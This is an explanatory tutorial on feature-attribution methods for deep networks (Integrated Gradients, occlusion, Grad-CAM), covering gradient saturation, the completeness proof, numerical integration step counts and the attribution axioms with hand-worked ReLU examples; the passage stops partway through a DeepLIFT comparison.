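# Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM for explaining deep networks in PyTorch

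## Why is the gradient at the input not enough to explain a prediction?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For example, the input might be a photograph and the output the model's score for "cat". Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and people who have to act on a prediction can use them too. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their method, Integrated Gradients, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists could use the result when deciding borderline cases.

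Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM are three attribution methods for deep networks. A simpler method is to differentiate the output with respect to the input and use the gradient as the attribution scores. This takes very little computation, and a small variation on it is exact for linear models. In deep networks, however, it can give a score of zero to the feature that decided the prediction.

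### Scores, logits and heat maps

For the purposes of attribution a trained network is just a function $F$. Its input is a vector $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common size for image classifiers, has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$, one number per pixel per colour channel. The output is a list of scores $F_1(x), \ldots, F_C(x)$, one for each of $C$ classes. These raw scores are the *logits*, and the *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

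$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{F_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{F_k(x)}}$$

An attribution concerns one output at a time, so from here on $F$ without a subscript means one chosen output, usually the score of the predicted class.

The explanation also depends on whether that output is the logit or the probability. Softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits to synthesise images typical of a class. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a different argument for logits. Suppose the output is a sigmoid (softmax for two classes) of $x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normally 0. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises from 0.5 to 1 and $x_1$ is credited with the whole 0.5. If both are 100,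 the output still rises only to 1, so each input is credited with 0.25 and looks less important because the other is present. If the output is the logit instead, each input that is present is credited with 100 in both cases.

The logit also has a flaw, according to the same paper. A feature that raises every class's logit equally gets credit for the "cat" logit even though it changes none of the probabilities. Papers differ in which output they explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used softmax scores, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a recent survey, uses the logit.

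An *attribution* is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ with one signed score per input feature. For an image, a *heat map* shows these scores as colours arranged in the shape of the image, typically red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

### Contributed, compared with what?

The word "contributed" hides a comparison. When people blame an outcome on a cause, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. But nobody can simply leave a pixel out of an input vector, since the network needs some number in every slot. Attribution therefore needs a stand-in for absence, and the reference input that supplies it is the *baseline*, $x'$. For object recognition Sundararajan and colleagues propose an all-black image, and for text a vector of zeros. (Whether black really amounts to "nothing there" is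 a matter of dispute, and the choice can change the explanation a good deal.)

A linear model shows what a fair score looks like once there is a baseline. Let

$$F(x) = w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_n x_n + b.$$

Moving feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, regardless of the other features' values, and these changes add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. With a baseline of zero, the score is $w_i x_i$, the coefficient times the feature value.

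Multiplying the gradient by the feature value does matter, though. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model of someone's capital in ten years, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The second investment has a coefficient nearly ten times as large as the first. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 and the second only 10,000, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints the last contribution as 1,000, evidently a slip, since the total requires 10,000.) Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients *local* attributions, which show where the next dollar would add most, and the products *global* attributions, which show where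 the final capital came from.

Even in this example, the answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is somebody who also put 100,000 dollars into the first investment but nothing into the second, the first investment contributes nothing to the difference between the two people, and the second still contributes 10,000 dollars.

### From coefficients to gradients

A deep network has no single coefficient per feature. It alternates linear layers with nonlinear functions, very often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Close to any particular input, however, the network behaves approximately like a linear model:

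$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\, \delta_i$$

The partial derivatives serve as the coefficients, and together they make up the *gradient*. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to get derivatives during training, computes all 150,528 partial derivatives in one backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made their *saliency maps* this way. They took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The maps do contain real information about where things are. Combined with a standard segmentation algorithm, they gave bounding boxes good enough for a top-five error of 46.4% on the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, from a network whose training data had included labels but no boxes. (The winning entry, which did not work under that handicap, had 29.9%.)

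But a saliency map is a local attribution, the analogue of the coefficients 1.05 and 10. To get the analogue of coefficient times value one multiplies by the input:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is *gradient times input*. Shrikumar and colleagues found in 2016 that it gave noticeably better maps than the gradient alone. They interpreted $a_i$ as the estimated drop in the output when feature $i$ goes to zero, which follows from setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ in the approximation above. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the formula therefore has a baseline of all zeros, even if the user didn't have one in mind. The estimate is exact for a linear model with that baseline, but otherwise it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at $x$ holds all the way to zero.

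### Saturation

It need not hold. Sundararajan and colleagues give about the smallest possible counterexample, a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

When $x$ is below 1, the quantity $1 - x$ is positive, the ReLU passes it through, and $F(x) = x$. When $x$ is above 1 the ReLU outputs zero and $F$ stays at 1 however large $x$ becomes. Some values:

| $x$ | $F(x)$ | Gradient | Gradient times input |
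|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the input rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The only feature must be responsible for the whole rise, yet the gradient at the input is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. The table shows that this score matches the output up to $x = 1$, where the output reaches its maximum, and then drops abruptly to 0. This flattening of the output, which leaves a gradient near zero at the input even though the feature matters, is called *saturation*.

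The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because a small change to the feature there doesn't change the output. This correctly describes the local effect of the feature, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 when it would have been 0 without the feature. Asking "why did the network call this a cat?" seems much more like asking for that second explanation.

The extrapolation can also overestimate an input's effect. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, which is zero until $x$ reaches 10. At $x = 10.01$ the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output.

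Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) showed in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that saturation also occurs in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier with 1,000 object classes. They took thirty random images and multiplied all the pixel intensities in each by a factor $\alpha$, which they raised gradually from 0 (black) to 1 (the original picture). For every image, the score of the predicted class flattened out as $\alpha$ increased, and for most of them it had done so by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flatten too, so the effect is not only due to softmax squashing large values.

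This has a direct consequence for gradient times input. By the chain rule, the slope of that curve at the original picture is

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha x)\right|_{\alpha = 1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores. Where the curve is flat, the scores sum to roughly zero, even if the output they are meant to account for is 0.99. In principle large positive and negative scores could be cancelling. For the one image whose gradients Sundararajan and colleagues plot in detail, the average size of the gradient is itself close to zero at full brightness, so there at least cancellation is not the main story.

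That image shows a camera, which the network labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with the largest gradients lie to the left of the camera or above it. The network might have been using something in the background that a human would not notice. Blacking out those regions tests this, and doing so left the label unchanged and raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. A drop would have been hard to interpret, because a partly blacked-out photograph is an unusual input, but the probability did not drop, so the network did not need the high-gradient pixels in those regions to make its prediction. This is a single image, but the paper reports the same failure in others, judged by eye.

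Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and flatten only after the network has learned those features well, when an input lies far from the boundary between classes. They do not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the gradient should be least informative for the network's highest-scoring predictions, although they also found saturation in images whose final score was well below 1.

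### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient at the input gives no information about the output away from that input. Two broad kinds of method can provide some. *Gradient-based* methods still use derivatives, but may evaluate them at other points or with respect to quantities other than the pixels. *Perturbation-based* methods change the input and measure what happens to the output. They need no access to the inside of the model, and their scores are easy to interpret because each one is an actual difference between two outputs. However, they take more computing time because every change requires another run of the network; Ancona and colleagues mention a method that can take hours on one image. The computing time of a gradient-based method does not grow with the number of features in this way.

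Measuring real changes to the input does not by itself solve saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a two-input version of the function above, $F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, just as the gradient does. The output falls only when both are removed together.

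Occlusion, the perturbation-based method of the three, goes back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered successive parts of an image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), is gradient-based but works on a convolutional layer inside the network. It weights the layer's *feature maps* (grids of activations that roughly preserve the layout of the image) by their gradients and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first described Integrated Gradients in 2016 and gave it its axiomatic form in 2017. It adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input, so in the one-input example it picks up the slope between 0 and 1 that the gradient at 2 misses. Grad-CAM takes its gradients only at the actual input, so saturation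 in the layers above the one it uses can still affect it.

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-feature-at-a-time occlusion, all with a zero baseline, give identical scores on a linear model. Any disagreement between these methods about a network therefore comes from its nonlinearity.

All three methods are available in Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe the library in *Captum*. PyTorch's official tutorial, *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), applies the methods in turn to a photograph of a cat, under the names `IntegratedGradients`, `Occlusion` and `LayerGradCam`.

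## How does Integrated Gradients compute its scores?

Integrated Gradients takes the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient over all the points on it. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ gives the position on the line, from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. If the baseline is a black image, the points in between are darkened copies of the input, like those used to show saturation in GoogLeNet.

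Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of the $i$th partial derivative along the line. The score is this average times the feature's change from its baseline value. In a linear model the average derivative is $w_i$, so the score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, as expected. Gradient times input has the same form as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, but it uses the derivative at the input instead of the average along the line.

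The factor $x_i - x'_i$ may look like a rescaling that somebody added afterwards, but it comes out of the chain rule. Write the path as $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. As $\alpha$ increases, feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(\gamma(\alpha)) + \cdots + (x_n - x'_n)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}(\gamma(\alpha)).$$

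*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, uses the chain rule to explain why Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the output's rate of change is a sum of these products, one for each feature. Integrated Gradients integrates each product separately over the whole path to get that feature's score. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore scores zero, whatever its gradient.

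### Why the scores add up

Integrate both sides of that equation from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side gives the total change in the output, $F(\gamma(1)) - F(\gamma(0)) = F(x) - F(x')$. The right side gives the sum of the scores. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x'),$$

which is completeness. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores divide up the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially useful where the size of the output matters and not only the top label, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. Nothing in the proof requires a straight line. Other routes from $x'$ to $x$ generally give different scores with the same sum.

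The proof requires $F$ to be smooth enough for the fundamental theorem of calculus to hold, and ReLU has a kink at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that $F$ be continuous and that its partial derivatives be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. Lerma and Lucas (2021) argue in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that continuity and differentiability almost everywhere are not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1.

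Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two conditions. $F$ must be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that for some constant $K$, moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. It must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks satisfy the first condition because each layer does. They normally satisfy the second too, but it fails if the path runs along a kink instead of crossing it. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies on that line.

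PyTorch still returns scores in such a case because it takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be zero. If the programmer wrote the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, then $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. With $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which is the same function, the scores are swapped. The sum is correct both times, but the split depends on how the programmer wrote the maximum.

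Near ties are a more realistic concern than exact ties along a whole stretch of the path, which seem unlikely in a trained network. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ for the input $(1.01, 1)$ and to $x_2$ for $(1, 1.01)$, although the two inputs hardly differ. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, identify a common class of functions for which the scores can be hypersensitive to the input, and another class for which they cannot.

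### A network worked by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues include a network with two inputs that is small enough to do on paper:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 1 - 1) = 1$ at the input $(3, 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the scores have to sum to 1.

The point at position $\alpha$ is $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Neither coordinate is negative, so the inner ReLUs change nothing, and the output there is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha - 1 - \alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. On the first half of the path this is zero and so is the gradient. On the second half the outer ReLU is on, the network computes $x_1 - 1 - x_2$, and the gradient is $(1, -1)$. The average gradient over the path is therefore $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and

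$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \times \left(-\tfrac12\right) = -0.5.$$

The Integrated Gradients scores sum to 1. Gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, because it uses the slope at the end of the path for the first half as well.

A mistaken calculation can also give 1.5 and −0.5. In *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user dropped the ReLUs, replaced $x_1$ by $\alpha x_1$, differentiated to get $\alpha$, and integrated $\alpha$ to get ½. This ½ doesn't depend on the network, and it matches the right answer only because the outer ReLU happens to switch on halfway along the path.

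At the input $(5, 2)$, the ReLU switches on at $\alpha = \tfrac13$, where $5\alpha - 1 - 2\alpha = 0$. The average gradient is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$, so the scores are $\tfrac{10}{3}$ and $-\tfrac43$, which sum to the output of 2. The forum user's calculation fails for this input because it would give 2.5 and −1, which sum to 1.5.

In the saturation example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at position $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is ½ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. This equals the whole rise in the output, whereas the gradient at the input was 0. In the two-input version, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, each feature scores ½, but removing the features one at a time gave both a score of zero.

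Integrated Gradients also removes the overestimate. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.01$, the slope is 1 on only the last thousandth of the path, so the score is 0.01 instead of 10.01.

### From an integral to a sum

For a real network nobody has a formula for the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it with a *Riemann sum*, an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

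Each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so $m$ steps require about $m$ times as much computation as a plain gradient, though a GPU can process many points in one batch.

This version evaluates the gradient at the right-hand end of each of the $m$ intervals. The left-hand rule uses the left-hand end, the midpoint rule uses the middle, and the trapezoid rule averages the left-hand and right-hand results. On the hand-worked network at $(3, 1)$, the gradient is nonzero at only four of the left-hand rule's points with ten steps (0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9), so the scores are 1.2 and −0.4, which sum to 0.8. For any even $m$, the left-hand rule's sum is too low by $2/m$, so it takes 40 steps to get within 5% and 200 to get within 1%.

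If the gradient changes smoothly along the path, the right-hand rule's error is at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2m$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change (*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, 2026). The midpoint rule uses the same number of gradient evaluations, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that its error can shrink in proportion to $1/m^2$ if the function and the path are smooth enough.

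*Gauss-Legendre quadrature* chooses both the positions and the weights of its $m$ points so that it integrates every polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The forum thread has a smooth example, $x e^y$ along the line from $(-0.5, -0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. A plain average over 1,000 points gives $x$ a score of 1.1599. With only three points, Gauss-Legendre gives 1.15989, which is correct to five decimal places.

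The gradient of a ReLU network does not change smoothly. It stays constant while the same set of ReLUs is on, and jumps when one of them switches. Here is what Gauss-Legendre does with the single jump in the hand-worked network at $(5, 2)$, where the scores should sum to 2:

| Points | Sum of the two scores | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.167 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1.927 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.943 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 1.953 | 2.4% |
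| 50 | 1.959 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.006 | 0.3% |

The last row agrees with a run on Captum's documentation page *Integrated Gradients*, which reports scores of 3.3428 and −1.3371 for this input with 100 steps.

Progress is slow because a rule samples the gradient only at its own points, so the jump can lie anywhere in the gap between two of them. The gaps are roughly $1/m$ wide, and the error is of that order whatever the weights. This fits a general result for integrands of limited smoothness, such as $|x - \xi|^s$. In *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature*, Xiang and Bornemann (2012) proved that the error of Gauss quadrature shrinks like $m^{-s-1}$ for $s \ge 2$, and supported the same rate for smaller $s$ with numerical experiments. A jump is the limiting case $s = 0$, which is just outside the theorem, but the pattern gives $1/m$ there.

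Gauss-Legendre may still be a sensible choice. Captum uses it by default, and the documentation describes it as the fastest to converge but gives no comparison. However, its exactness on high-degree polynomials does not imply that it works well for networks. Trefethen (2021), in *Exactness of quadrature formulas*, argues that even for ordinary integrals this property fails to predict performance, and that Gauss quadrature's advantage over simpler rules is unrelated to it.

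Another option is to smooth the network by replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that this reduces the number of points needed for a one-layer network. But the scores then describe a slightly different model.

### Exact scores for ReLU networks

The jumps in the gradient make quadrature harder, but the gradient is constant between them, so the integral can be computed exactly. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) follow the path layer by layer and find every point where a ReLU switches. The integral is then the sum of one gradient evaluation from each piece between neighbouring switches, weighted by the length of the piece.

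Using a black baseline, they applied this to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The exact scores let them measure how far off the usual approximation was. First they used as many steps as it took for the scores to add up to about $F(x) - F(x')$, the check Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Then they counted how many steps the approximation needed to come within 5% of the exact scores and stay there.

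| Network | Linear pieces on the path | Error when the sum looked right | Steps for 5%, left-hand rule | Steps for 5%, trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

(These are averages, and the step counts leave out images that needed more than 1,000.)

The trapezoid rule needs at least a third fewer steps on the smaller networks and about a sixth fewer on the large one. It adds almost no computation per step, since it differs from the left-hand rule only in how it weights the two ends of the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it but note that every network had some images on which it did worse, as expected when the gradient jumps.

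The errors of 24 to 45% are more troubling, because in those runs the scores had passed the completeness check. The check only compares the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the numerical error in one integral, that of the summed integrand. But an image has one integral per pixel and channel, and if the approximation gives one pixel 0.1 too much and another 0.1 too little, the sum doesn't change. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that the gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true error. A large gap means that there are too few steps, but a small gap can occur by chance. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw cases where five samples gave a very accurate result and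 four or six a very poor one.

Computing the scores exactly takes a few seconds on many small networks, but can require about 14,000 gradients per image on large ones. Exact computation doesn't work for layers that aren't piecewise linear, such as the attention layers in language models.

### Where the steps should go

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to keep the error within 5%, and they advise adding more if the scores don't add up to the correct total. For a translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network is highly nonlinear.

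The Distill article shows that the difficulty lies near the start of the path. It plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, at 500 evenly spaced points between a baseline and a photograph. The score of the correct class rises steeply at small $\alpha$ and then flattens. A second curve shows the running sum of the approximate pixel scores as $\alpha$ increases. By eye, it follows the output closely, so 500 steps seem to be enough to approximate the total.

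Evenly spaced steps are inefficient on such a curve. If nearly all of the output's increase happens before $\alpha = 0.2$, as it did for most of the GoogLeNet images, only four of 20 steps fall in that range. With 500 steps, about 100 do.

The obvious remedy is to put more steps there, each covering a shorter interval. This doesn't change what the method computes. *Explainability of genotype embedding models* makes the general point that traversing a fixed path on a different schedule doesn't change the exact integral, so any difference in the scores is numerical error.

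*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) divides the path into intervals and gives more steps to those where the class probability changes most. On ImageNet models, it met the same convergence thresholds 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing. Swain and Singhi instead look for where the gradient changes fastest, averaged over all features. They estimate these positions from 200 images and reuse them for every image. For Inception V3, the gradient changes fastest near $\alpha = 0.1$, which they interpret as the point where a darkened image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

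With 16 steps, their placement reduced the completeness error from 71% to 40%, and with 64 steps from 17% to 12%. With 128 steps, well inside the recommended range, it made practically no difference (6.6% against 6.5%), and the average error was still above 5%. The fourfold saving in their abstract comes from variants of Integrated Gradients that use other paths; for the straight-line path, the saving is less than twofold.

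Placing steps by the output alone could give wrong pixel scores that still pass the completeness check. Completeness holds for any part of the path, so where the output is flat, the contributions of all the pixels must sum to nearly zero, either because each is tiny or because large ones cancel. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for Inception V3 into a rising part and a saturated, or flat, part and computed a map from each. The two maps differed substantially, and the saturated one looked much noisier. The full Integrated Gradients map was more similar to the noisy one. The flat part therefore contributes a great deal to individual scores even though it adds little to their total, so a schedule that takes too few steps there could get those scores wrong. Swain and Singhi's criterion looks safer because it takes account of every feature's gradient.

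*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) goes further and concentrates the integral itself on the part of the path where the output rises. It argues that gradients are unimportant to the decision wherever the output does not increase. This is doubtful, because for the linear model $F = x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 0 along the entire path, yet the two features contribute 1 and −1. Giving a stretch of the path extra weight changes the method, whereas sampling it more finely does not, though the noise in the saturated part may well be a good reason to want a different method.

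*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over baselines drawn from the line between $x'$ and $x$, and proves that this is equivalent to weighting the gradient at each $\alpha$ by the probability that the drawn baseline lies before that point. If the baselines are drawn uniformly, the weight is $\alpha$. The hand-worked network at $(3, 1)$ then gets scores of 1.125 and −0.375. They sum to 0.75, which is the output minus its average along the path, so they don't satisfy completeness in the original sense.

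### Step counts for language models

Language models tend to need more steps than the original range suggests. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 and measured the convergence delta, Captum's measure of the completeness gap. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the delta changed little beyond about 500 steps. A Qwen model converged more slowly and less steadily, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it.

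Since the cases differ so much, one can also set the number of points separately for each. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. Not counting the trial runs, this required 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 points for all of them.

Crediting whole layers instead of input features doesn't require the integral. *IG-Lens* (2026) follows a language model's internal state from layer to layer and credits each step with the measured change in output. These changes add up exactly to the total change, even with one step per layer. Dividing a step's change among separate input components would still require the gradient, so this method doesn't extend to pixels or words. Because the sum is exact however many steps are used, users can't rely on it to check whether they used enough.

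How much computing time to spend on accuracy depends on how the scores will be used. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to rank the words of news items as part of a detector for maliciously altered text. The ranking stopped improving after 25 steps, but the detector improved up to 100. From 10 to 100 steps, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.803 to 0.839, and the time per text rose from 0.04 to 0.30 seconds.

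## Do the axioms single out Integrated Gradients, and are they enough?

It is hard to tell from a heat map whether an attribution method works. If the map for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf it sits on, the method may be wrong, or the network may really use leaves to recognise butterflies. Deleting the highlighted pixels can't reliably distinguish these explanations, since the score might fall only because the network never saw such images in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of any empirical test that separated errors of the method from errors of the model and from side effects of altering the image. They therefore listed properties, called *axioms*, that a good method should have, and argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type with all of them.

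### The axioms and a test for each

*Sensitivity (a)* requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom for the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ with baseline 0, where it gives a score of 0. Integrated Gradients satisfies it with a score of 1.

Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail on the two-input network worked by hand above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, yet both methods give $x_2$ a score of zero. Both methods send a signal backwards from the output to the inputs and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative, as it always is at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

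*Sensitivity (b)*, which economists call *dummy*, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. For example, if $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$, a method that divides the change in output equally among the features gives each ½. Those scores have the right sum, but they violate the axiom because $F$ does not depend on $x_2$.

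*Completeness* requires the scores to sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrated Gradients satisfies this by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Removing features one at a time does not satisfy it for $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, where both scores are 0 although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger version of sensitivity (a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity (a) for Integrated Gradients but not for every method. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that matches the baseline, so if only one feature differs, that feature receives the whole change in output. Another method could assign the change to a feature that matches the baseline and still satisfy completeness.

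*Linearity* requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $x_1 x_2$ and $(1, 0)$ for $x_1$. For $2x_1x_2 + 3x_1$ it gives $(4, 1)$, which equals $2(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) + 3(1, 0)$. Absolute gradients, as in the original saliency maps, violate linearity. The models $x$ and $-x$ each get a score of 1, but their sum is the constant 0, which gets 0 instead of 2.

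*Symmetry preservation* requires two features to get the same score if swapping them never changes the output, their values are equal in the input, and their values are equal in the baseline. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ must get equal scores in $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. A method that always raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before raising $x_2$ would fail on $x_1 x_2$ with the same input and baseline. The output stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises and reaches 1 when $x_2$ does, so $x_2$ would get all the credit.

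### Two networks that compute the same function

The remaining axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues test it with this pair:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and there the outer ReLU returns 0 in both networks. So $f$ and $g$ are the same function.

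DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives them different scores. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative used in backpropagation with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. When the input goes from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the input to the outer ReLU of $f$ changes from −1 to 1 and its output changes from 0 to 1. The ratio is ½, which halves the contributions of the two features from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5.

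In $g$ the loss occurs earlier, inside $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. That unit's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, so $x_1$ gets $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$. Nothing reduces the contribution of $x_2$, which stays at −1.

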